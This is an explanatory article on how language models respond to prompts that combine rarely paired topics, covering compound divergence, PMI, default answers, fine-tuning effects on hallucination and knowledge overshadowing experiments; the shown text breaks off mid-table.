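# What language models do with prompts that combine rarely paired topics

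## What makes a combination of topics unfamiliar to a model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models to write replies. The program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The text a user types in is called the prompt. Users write prompts that nobody has written before, including some that combine subjects rarely written about together. The model's training text may then contain plenty about each subject but almost nothing about the two together.

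Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word throughout a huge collection of text (books, news, Wikipedia, web pages), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the actual next word a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next words. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for non-specialists, point out that predicting well soon requires more than grammar, since finishing a sentence about the year of the Declaration of Independence requires something that works like knowledge of 1776.

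Fine-tuning continues adjusting the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Developers often then train the model on people's preferences between answers. These later stages help greatly in turning a text predictor into a system that responds to requests.

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two types. In covariate shift, the input changes but the right answer stays the same. For example, every dog in the training pictures sits on grass, and the test picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Semantic shift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, as when someone shows a fox to a system that can only answer "dog" or "cat". Combining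 two well-known subjects mostly produces covariate shift, because the facts about each subject don't change.

### Parts, pairings and formats

An example is the prompt "Explain maritime salvage law to a sourdough baker, using what she knows from her work." Salvage law governs the reward due to someone who rescues a ship or its cargo from danger at sea. Lawyers have written a great deal about it, as bakers have about sourdough, but there must be very few texts that cover both.

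The prompt would be unfamiliar in another way if it asked about a salvage treaty that governments signed last week. The model would not know the treaty's terms, and skill at combining subjects would not supply them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a knowledge gap in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They argue that adjusting the model on the incoming questions cannot close the gap, since the questions do not contain the missing facts. The system has to look them up or state that it lacks them.

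*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear definition of an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a model might be trained on the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question pattern in the test question appeared in training, and only the arrangement is new. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle such new arrangements correctly.

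Keysers and colleagues also put a number on the novelty. For each compound, let p be its share of the training set and q its share of the test set. Then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

where the sum runs over all compounds. The result is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and 1 when they have no compound in common. The small exponent on p makes presence in training matter much more than frequency: a compound with a share of one in a million still enters the sum as 0.25, while an absent one enters as zero. A similar formula with both exponents at 0.5 measures the atoms, and Keysers and colleagues hold that figure at 0.02 or below, so that a model's errors come from the pairings and not from strange vocabulary.

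An unusual format can also make a prompt unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction whose layout is ordinary for the pretraining text but unusual among the fine-tuning examples. The model may fail to follow the instruction even if it has all the knowledge it needs. Typos can also lower accuracy. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put one-character typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Suresh and colleagues tested none of the flagship models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on those models is an open question.

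Real prompts can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. Wang and colleagues imagine a clinician who asks about a novel drug in a novel patient population, a question that departs from the training data in knowledge, subject area and task format. If the model answers badly, no one can tell from the answer alone which of these differences caused the failure. Researchers studying rare pairings therefore have to check that the model can handle each part separately in the same format.

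### Why most pairings are rare

A list of 10,000 topics makes about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. Suppose, generously, that a training set has a billion documents and that each touches ten topics. Each document then contains 120 triples, so the whole set contains 120 billion, counting repeats. More than a quarter of the possible triples therefore cannot appear in it.

How many documents cover each pair depends on how finely the topics are divided. With 10,000 topics, there are 50 million pairs, and 45 billion occurrences spread evenly over them would give each pair 900 documents. But that list is coarse, and maritime salvage law would probably fall under "law" or "shipping". With a million finer topics, there are 500 billion pairs, and the same billion documents can contain at most 9% of them.

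Occurrences are also spread unevenly. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) notes that linguistic phenomena generally follow a Zipf distribution even in large pretraining sets, with a few items very frequent and most rare. Topics very probably follow the same pattern, with some pairs, such as wine and cheese, appearing together in thousands of documents and many others in none.

### Measuring how rarely two topics meet

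A raw count of shared documents is a poor measure of how unusual a pairing is, because obscure topics share few documents with anything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed it as a way to find words that belong together:

PMI(x, y) = log2 [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero means that x and y occur together as often as expected by chance. Each increase of one doubles that rate, and each decrease of one halves it. In 15 million words of news text, Church and Hanks found a PMI of 10.7 for "doctors" followed closely by "nurses".

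Suppose that in a corpus of a billion documents, sourdough appears in 1,000,000 and salvage law in 100,000. If the two topics were independent, we would expect them to appear together in 1,000,000 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 100 documents. If they appear together in only one, their PMI is log2(1/100), or about −6.6.

If the two never occur together, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Geigle, Mei and Zhai (2018), in *Feature Engineering for Text Data*, describe two common fixes: set PMI to zero for pairs that never occur, or keep only the positive values. Either may do for building word representations, but neither works for studying rare combinations, because both score a pair that never occurs the same as one that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal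 Models*, found that accuracy rises with PMI in models that handle images and text. To include pairs that never occur, they added 1 to every pair count and 10,000 to every single-word count, a technique called smoothing. The result is finite but partly arbitrary, because it depends on the amounts added. In the sourdough example, adding 1 to a pair count of zero gives −6.6, and adding 0.1 gives about −10.

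PMI can also mislead when counts are small. If two topics each appear in 1,000 of the same billion documents, they would be expected to share only 0.001 documents by chance, so finding no overlap is no evidence that anything keeps them apart. Church and Hanks noted that, in their own data, strongly negative values are hard to observe unless the chance count is large. If the two topics do share a single document, PMI jumps to about +10, which looks like a close association although the training set contains only one example of it. Church and Hanks ignored pairs with five or fewer joint occurrences for this sort of reason. Anyone who wants to know whether a model had material on a pairing needs the raw count as well as the PMI.

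PMI also depends on how close two words must be to count as occurring together. Church and Hanks counted pairs of words within five words of each other, and observed that narrow windows pick up fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", while wide ones pick up broader relations of meaning. Suppose that the one document with both sourdough and salvage law is a local newspaper page with a recipe at the top and a court report at the bottom. PMI is −6.6 when counted by document, but minus infinity when counted by sentence, because no sentence contains both. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) proposes counting only documents in which the two words are closer together than chance would explain. For topics, the document is the more natural unit, because an explanation that links two subjects may run over several paragraphs. But some documents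 mention both subjects without linking them, so document counts overstate how much real linking the model had to learn from.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to pin down

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is very unlikely given the training data. This is easy to judge for a small model with a known training set but hard for a model with massive pretraining. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories that they expected to contain no typos, so that any typo would be OOD.

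The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training datasets are so large that it is hard to tell what they leave out, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between what is in and out "blurry". Familiarity also depends on how narrowly the topics are defined. Almost any prompt of a few dozen words is new as an exact string, even though it almost always consists of words that occur millions of times in the training data. Most definitions of a topic fall between these two extremes.

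Another obstacle is that many developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot count anything in it. Wang and colleagues add that one model has several training distributions, and that an input can be likely under one and unlikely under another. They define out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each training stage, with a probability threshold for each. Applying this definition requires choosing the thresholds, and nobody outside the company can compute the probabilities for a commercial model.

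Researchers work around this by using open models and datasets as stand-ins. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read images and text, estimates how far its material overlaps with the training data of open models, then infers the same for closed ones. Qu and Xie provide some support for this kind of inference. They found that counts from an open collection of 400 million captions predicted the errors of a system with an undisclosed image-training set almost as well as those of a system trained on the captions. This suggests that web collections share roughly the same rare pairs. Extending results from open to closed models is still an inference, however, and it doesn't account for text that a company licensed, commissioned or generated for itself.

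The uncertainty also makes success harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. A good answer to a supposedly rare prompt may therefore show that the model can combine the topics, or only that the prompt was less rare than its author thought. It is safest to treat being out-of-distribution (OOD) as a matter of degree, and to keep "rare combination" for the narrower case of topics that are each common in the training data but seldom appear together.

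### Absent from the data, but not necessarily hard

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small models on 100 million words of English and tested them on an unusual construction, as in "a beautiful five days". An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the proper phrase above each of four scrambled or incomplete versions, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%. When the researchers removed all 2,448 examples of the construction that they had detected and trained new models, those still scored 47%. The new models seem to have learned much of the construction from related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. When the researchers removed these phrases too, the unseen construction became less probable.

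This evidence concerns grammar rather than subject matter, and the models are tiny by current standards. It still shows that something missing from the training data isn't necessarily beyond a model's ability. Similarly, a model may be able to answer the sourdough prompt even if nobody has explained salvage law to bakers, provided many writers have explained law to laypeople and technical subjects through cooking.

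The novelty of a combination may also be an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose in all three model designs they tested. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, dispute that this divergence explains the difficulty. When they trained small models on sentences with more kinds of structure, the models handled new combinations better. If this result carries over to topics, the number of kinds of pairing in the training data may matter more than whether the data included the particular pairing in the prompt.

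### Five possible results

Suppose a model receives the sourdough prompt. The reply can go in five broad directions.

- It combines the topics. A neighbour wades into a flooding bakery and saves a valuable sourdough starter; at sea, a rescuer like that could claim a reward, but only if something of value survived. A good reply adds that on land the neighbour would usually have no such claim.
- It drops one topic. The baker gets a competent summary of salvage law with no bread in it, or advice on how to salvage a collapsed loaf.
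- It is generic. Both fields reward patience, experience and respect for the rules, which would suit a florist asking about tax law just as well.
- It invents a false link, such as a "bakers' clause" in an old salvage treaty.
- It abstains or asks. The model replies that it does not know enough, or asks which country's law the baker has in mind.

An output is faithful if it agrees with everything the prompt states and does everything the prompt asks. A reply that drops a topic or stays generic is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. A reply built around an invented detail may be faithful and still be false. Studies that score only faithfulness will miss this error, and studies that score only factual accuracy will pass a true summary that leaves out one of the topics.

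A model deserves credit for abstaining only when it lacks information it needs. Wang and colleagues worry about silent failure, in which a system gives a fluent wrong answer when it should have abstained. That worry is justified for the prompt about last week's treaty, but refusing the sourdough prompt would itself be a failure, because the model has the information it needs on both topics. Whether the model's internal signals distinguish these two cases is a separate question. A single reply can also fall under more than one heading. For example, it may open with the flooded bakery and stop mentioning the baker by the third paragraph.

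## Default answers when a prompt is unfamiliar

A neural network, the kind of program behind every current language model, produces an output for any input, however strange. One simple theory is that its output for a very strange input is roughly the single answer that would have worked best in training without using the inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call this answer the optimal constant solution in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that networks' outputs often drift towards it as inputs become less like the training data. But almost all of their evidence comes from image classifiers, and the theory needs a lot of adjustment before it applies to a chatbot.

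### The best answer without an input

A network learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Write L(f, y) for the loss from predicting f when the right answer is y. With N training examples, the optimal constant solution is the single f that minimizes

(1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the right answers in the training set. The inputs don't appear in the formula at all.

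Suppose a classifier sorts a company's mail, and its training set consists of 60% complaints, 30% questions and 10% praise. Its loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. If it had to give every letter the same three probabilities, the best choice would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average loss of 0.90. Equal thirds would give an average loss of 1.10. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 1.26, because the loss is very large when either of the two rarer labels is correct.

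According to the theory, the classifier should assign probabilities of about 60/30/10 to a letter in an alphabet it wasn't trained on. Those probabilities reflect appropriate uncertainty, but software that acts only on the top label will still file the letter as a complaint. The default answer depends on the loss function. A network trained with a squared-error loss to estimate ages from photographs would respond to an unfamiliar photograph with the average age in its training set.

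Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. For example, they showed sketches to networks trained on photographs, and clip art to networks trained on product shots of furniture. Seven of the datasets contain images, and the eighth contains Amazon reviews. For the reviews, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, to label text rather than write it.

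A second, simple classifier, trained to tell each test set from the training data, measured how far apart the two were. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test item came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly consistently across datasets, network designs and three loss functions.

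The only text result is weaker than the others. To exaggerate the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews from new users that the model had misclassified. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones, so this selection alone may have moved the average towards the constant.

The OOD score also has a flaw, which the paper acknowledges. It measures how recognisable a test set is, which doesn't always match how hard it is. A test set containing only one kind of training example would score high even though the network handles it well. For the same reason, a set of prompts that all paired bread with law would score close to 1, even if a model answered every one correctly.

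### How the constants take over

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. Kang and colleagues examined the layers of networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. In the later layers, the numbers from familiar inputs lined up well with the weights. Those from rotated or noisy inputs lined up less well, so the products shrank from layer to layer until mostly the biases were left. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

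Suppose a toy version of the mail classifier has final biases equal to the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that with no signal it gives complaint 60%, a third label 30% and praise 10%. A familiar thank-you letter adds 4 to the score for praise, which raises that label from 10% to 86%. If an odd typeface shrinks the signal to a tenth, the letter adds only 0.4, and the classifier gives praise 14% and complaint 57%.

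But the signal doesn't always shrink. When Kang and colleagues altered digit images with an adversarial attack, which deliberately changes pixels to mislead a network, the internal signals grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. Random noise had a similar effect on a network that estimated ages from faces. Adding noise raised the predicted ages, while blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

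The more relevant exception for combined topics is that a strange input can contain pieces to which the network responds strongly. Those pieces then determine the output instead of the network's constants. A prompt about maritime salvage law and sourdough contains many such pieces.

The fallback also depends on what the developer penalizes. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the same rewards for every input will favour abstaining. The networks did abstain more as inputs became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer during its training.

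### From a single label to running text

For next-word prediction, the optimal constant solution is the overall frequency of each word in the training text. A model that reverted to it would output a random scatter of common words such as "the" and "of" rather than a bland essay. Replies to odd prompts seldom look like random words.

When a language model writes running text for an unfamiliar prompt, it usually falls back on a default answer only in part. The output either fits many prompts or fits the familiar part of this one. One reason is that real prompts are only partly unfamiliar, so the model can still draw on the parts it recognizes. Another is that once the reply has an ordinary opening sentence, the model predicts the next word from the prompt and that sentence together, which is a less unusual context than the prompt alone.

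Older language models followed an explicit rule about which part of an unfamiliar prompt to keep. An n-gram model counts which words follow each short sequence in its training text. If it has to continue "the pizza ate" but has never counted that sequence, it backs off, meaning it drops the earlier words and looks up what usually follows "ate" alone, probably "the" or "a". The word "pizza" then has no effect on the prediction. The model always drops the earliest words first, however important they are.

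Neural models have no such rule. Bau and Andreas (2021) studied what they do instead in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* They trained small networks on English, Finnish, Mandarin and some artificial languages. They then cut sentences off at random points and added a common word that had a very low probability there under the trained model. The last word (the local context) and the rest of the sentence (the global context) now supported different predictions. In each case, they compared the network's next-word probabilities with those of two simple predictors, one that uses only the last word and one that ignores it.

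The predictor that used only the last word came closer to the network's behaviour in English and the artificial languages, while the other predictor came closer in Finnish and Mandarin. Neither word order nor grammatical complexity explained this difference. A mixture of the two predictors often matched the network much better than either did alone, and in several cases nearly as well as a second copy of the network trained from a different random start. Bau and Andreas chose the mixing weights on the test sentences, which makes the mixtures look slightly better than they are.

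Multiplying the two sets of probabilities worked slightly better than averaging them. The difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose the last word suggests baking, the rest of the sentence suggests a shipwreck, and only three next words are possible:

| Next word | Last word only | Rest of sentence only | Averaged | Multiplied and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dough | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.26 |
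| wreck | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Averaging the probabilities from the two contexts ranks "dough" and "wreck" highest. Multiplying them ranks "time" first, because neither context makes it unlikely. Multiplying would also favor a word that links the two subjects, but it favors any word that fits almost every context. If something like this happens with whole topics, a model could drift into generic text even while taking both topics into account. This is speculation, since Bau and Andreas studied one out-of-place word at a time in networks with a few layers.

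They also found that training could slightly change how much the networks relied on the last word. Randomly switching off internal signals during training increased this reliance. Randomly swapping input words reduced it, though the reduction was clear only in the artificial languages. The network's design therefore doesn't fix which part of the context has more influence. Position isn't the only factor either, since in knowledge overshadowing the more common condition in a prompt determines the answer.

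### Fluent translations of the wrong sentence

Earlier machine translation systems sometimes fell back on phrases typical of their training text when the input was unfamiliar. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German-to-English systems on one kind of text each and tested them on the others. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". The older statistical systems tended to leave unknown German words in place, which reads badly but lets the reader see that something is wrong.

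Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2020), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, also found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, the statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but lost fluency, while the neural ones mostly stayed fluent but lost the meaning.

A neural translation system predicts each word from the source sentence and the translation so far. When the source was unfamiliar, the system plausibly relied less on it and more on the partial translation. The output was then a fallback, because it was typical of the training text, but it was also specific and sounded confident, so a search for vague or generic wording would have missed it.

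### What fine-tuning teaches as a fallback

Chat models can also learn a default answer during fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They call a query unfamiliar if it has a familiar format but needs knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Unlike the sourdough prompt, the prompt about last week's salvage treaty fits that definition.

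Fine-tuning examples can also be unfamiliar. For example, a developer might include a question about who directed an obscure film, along with the correct name, when the model didn't learn to associate the two in pretraining. The model can still reduce its loss on such examples by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them, such as a plausible director's name. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". It is again the optimal constant solution, but calculated over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They hypothesize that the fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a user's question is unfamiliar.

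The researchers used the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, to score how unfamiliar each question was. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option. For TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, they sampled 12 replies per question and counted the wrong ones. They then changed what the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples taught and kept the other training details fixed.

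| Test | Answers attached to the unfamiliar examples | Result as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Probabilities approached 25% each |
| MMLU | Half B, half C | Probabilities approached 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA | The true answers | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | A mix, with "I don't know" assigned regardless of familiarity | No increase in "I don't know" |

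The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both models were fine-tuned on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only the model whose training paired those answers with unfamiliar questions later gave them mainly where they were appropriate.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn high rewards. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. This is better than −3 but worse than 0, so a model with no relevant information should guess under the first scheme and abstain under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme guessed more often and the one trained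 under the second abstained more often.

The rewards also determine how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it. An answer with probability p of being correct has an average reward of 5p − 3. If abstaining has a reward of 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. If abstaining has a reward of −3, the same as an error, answering is better whenever p is above zero, even on an open trivia question with millions of possible answers. A developer who sets the rewards this way is in effect training the model to make things up when it doesn't know the answer.

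Longer texts are harder to supervise because each one contains many claims. Developers often supervise them with a reward model, a second network that scores replies. Reward models also have default ratings for unfamiliar answers, which depend on their training. When the unfamiliar examples in training were all correct, or all incorrect, the reward model came to rate unfamiliar answers the same way. A reward model that rates unfamiliar answers as correct is dangerous because it gives high scores to invented details.

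Kang and colleagues therefore trained a cautious reward model on text that Llama 2 7B itself had written. On unfamiliar subjects that text was mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores there. They then used it to fine-tune Llama for writing biographies and plot summaries, and an automatic fact checker counted the true and false claims:

| Fine-tuning method | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
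|---|---|---|
| Example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward also made replies on unfamiliar subjects vaguer. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on example texts invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy, while the model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. The cautious method did not reduce the number of true claims compared with training on example texts, so most of what disappeared was false. Still, training can evidently reward generic replies, because a vague sentence is less likely to contain an error.

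These experiments give the best available evidence on where a chat model's default answers come from, but they cover questions the model could not answer. Kang and colleagues say that many real queries are only partly familiar and leave those for later work. The sourdough prompt, with its two well-known subjects, is an extreme case of a partly familiar query. A model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions might abstain on that pairing too, or it might answer as usual. The experiments don't show which it would do, and they used only one small model from 2023.

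### Replies to prompts with almost no topic

Another way to look for a default is to prompt models without a topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open-weight models short openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Each model generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

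The 16 models' texts fell into 123 subject categories with at least 50 texts each, including cooking, archaeology and military matters, rather than converging on one bland default. The mix depended on the developer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics in just over half of their texts. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%) and psychology (7.6%). DeepSeek's models produced religious text more often than the others, at 4.6%, and the Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16, assigned the subject labels. Its labels matched those of each of two other models on only 72% to 75% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the broad pattern held with all three.

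Kwon and Zou's findings suggest that these preferences do not reliably predict which half of a prompt a model will drop. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, but it is not necessarily worse than the other models on law benchmarks. Kwon and Zou explain this gap by the strong influence that an explicit task has on the output. The low percentage is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS would drop salvage law in favor of bread.

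The chat template greatly affected the models' default answers. With it, the models often responded to an empty opening by asking what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou also asked 14 models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, a currency and a shadow. At least some of the sameness in chatbot replies therefore comes from the chat format and the training that goes with it, rather than from a lack of variety in the pretrained model.

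In 6.8% of the texts, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, usually until it reached the length limit. The rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek models and 10.3% for the Qwen models.

### Replies to unreadable prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often a model responds to meaningless prompts with a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens. Their prompts are strings of characters from several scripts, built from 40 tokens, with no clear request.

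Runaway replies can be too rare to count by plain sampling, so Eshra and colleagues estimated their frequency in stages. For GPT-OSS-20B, they ran 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies had at least 1,425 tokens. From those prompts they built a new set of 1,000 whose replies all reached that length, and 18.2% of this set reached 20,000 tokens. They therefore estimated that about 1.8% of replies (0.1 × 0.182) reach 20,000 tokens. They checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed.

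Given random tokens from the same source, the ten open-weight models ran past the limit on between 0.13% of prompts (Nemotron-3.5-Lightning) and 100% (Phi-4-reasoning, tested on 200 prompts). Two commercial models also produced runaway replies. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, did so on about 1.3% of the prompts, and in nearly all of those cases its hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so a user would have received no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high setting, did so on about 0.03%, but a safety filter had blocked 73% of the prompts, so a direct comparison would be unfair.

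None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. When Eshra and colleagues changed the source of the random tokens, the estimate for one Nemotron model rose from 0.9% to 54.5%.

Most replies were short (the median for GPT-OSS-20B was about 330 tokens). The long ones are informative mainly for how they went wrong. In one, Qwen3.5-9B drafted a sensible request for clarification, labelled it final and then kept redrafting it until it hit the limit. In another, Mistral 7B invented a user who wanted an overview of United States history and then wrote one, falling back on a very common task in place of an impossible one. Eshra and colleagues picked these replies as illustrations, so the frequency of each pattern is unknown. They did not test the flagship models of late 2026.

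### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varies how often two topics appear together in the training data of a large chat model. A direct test could keep the baker and the request for an explanation fixed and change only the other subject, from nutrition to tax law to maritime salvage. Researchers would first have to check that the model can explain each subject on its own.

Such a test could also distinguish between the explanations. If the internal signal shrinks as pairings become rarer, the replies should become more alike, regardless of the second subject. If the model instead combines the demands of both subjects by something like multiplication, the replies should still mention both subjects but include only remarks that would suit either. If the fallback comes from fine-tuning, two chat models built on the same pretrained model should fail in different ways on the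 same prompt. The last prediction would be the easiest to check, because several fine-tuned versions of the same open model are often available.

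## Training experiments on pairings that are rare in the data

To show that a pairing's rarity causes an error, researchers must control how often the model sees that pairing in training. Few can control the full training data of a large chat model, so researchers train small models on artificial text or fine-tune larger ones on invented facts. In these experiments, models often base their answers on the more common part of a prompt. They can also fail to connect two facts learned separately, unless they write out the intermediate steps.

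### When the more common condition decides the answer

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce knowledge overshadowing, an error in which a model bases its answer on the more common condition in a prompt and ignores the rarer one. The training text presumably mentions North Korea with its leader far more often than with any singer, so the word "singer" had little effect. This differs from a default answer to an unfamiliar question, because the right answer may well have been in the training data.

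The formal definition uses two sets of true statements that share some of their words. The common set has m statements and the rare set has n, with m larger than n. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". Overshadowing occurs if the model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The relative hallucination rate is

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) ÷ p(common answer | common prompt)

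If a trained model gives "Year" after "Happy New" 95% of the time and after "Happy Groundhog" 76% of the time, R is 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.80. Dividing by the "Happy New" rate corrects for models that have not fully learned the common answer.

Zhang and colleagues expected R to depend on three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is m ÷ n. Model size, S, is the number of parameters. Relative length, L, compares the whole prompt with the part that sets it apart:

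L = (length of shared words + length of distinguishing words) ÷ length of distinguishing words

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. With "opera singer" instead, L would be (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, and the model should make the error less often.

To test this, the researchers trained models on sequences of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary, so that no outside knowledge could help. They set P at six values from 2:1 to 100:1 and L at values up to 100:1, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They changed one quantity at a time. R rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of each:

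R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α is the slope and P₀ is the value of P at which the line reaches zero. Both are fitted to the data. Each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to R, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The line has to flatten eventually, because the error rate cannot go far above 100%. The formulas for L and S have the same form.

The same lines also worked fairly well as predictions for models fine-tuned on readable sentences. In one task, five invented events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the model had to say where the sixth took place. Across tasks of this kind, the predicted rates were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

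All the training statements were consistent with their answers, so bad data cannot explain the errors. The rare pairing was also always present in the training data, so these experiments concern pairings that a model has seen too rarely rather than never.

### A check against a public training set

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares errors made by OLMo, an open model, with counts from its published training text, Dolma. One prompt to the 7-billion-parameter version was "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists", and the answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Dolma contains 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. A request for male nurses produced footballers, with counts of 112,177 and 5,124.

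This check is much weaker than the training experiments. It reports only five prompts, all failures, and doesn't show how often OLMo answered similar prompts correctly. The search probably covered only narrow wordings, since it found no mentions of female AI scientists in a collection of three trillion tokens. In one of the five failures, OLMo named Albert Einstein when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity. The ratio for that prompt was just 1.6 to 1, and models are known to neglect negation, so popularity alone can hardly explain the error.

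Prompt length is easier to test on commercial models because the test requires no access to the training data. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they also listed the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a live cat. This fits the law, since "dead" made up a smaller part of the longer prompt, but it is a single example.

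### Do larger models overshadow more?

Both papers on overshadowing claim that larger models make this error more often. The proposed reason is that larger models are better at compressing their training text into general patterns, and the rare cases disappear into those patterns. The 2024 paper gives rates for individual models trained on random sequences (in %):

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
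|---|---|---|---|---|---|
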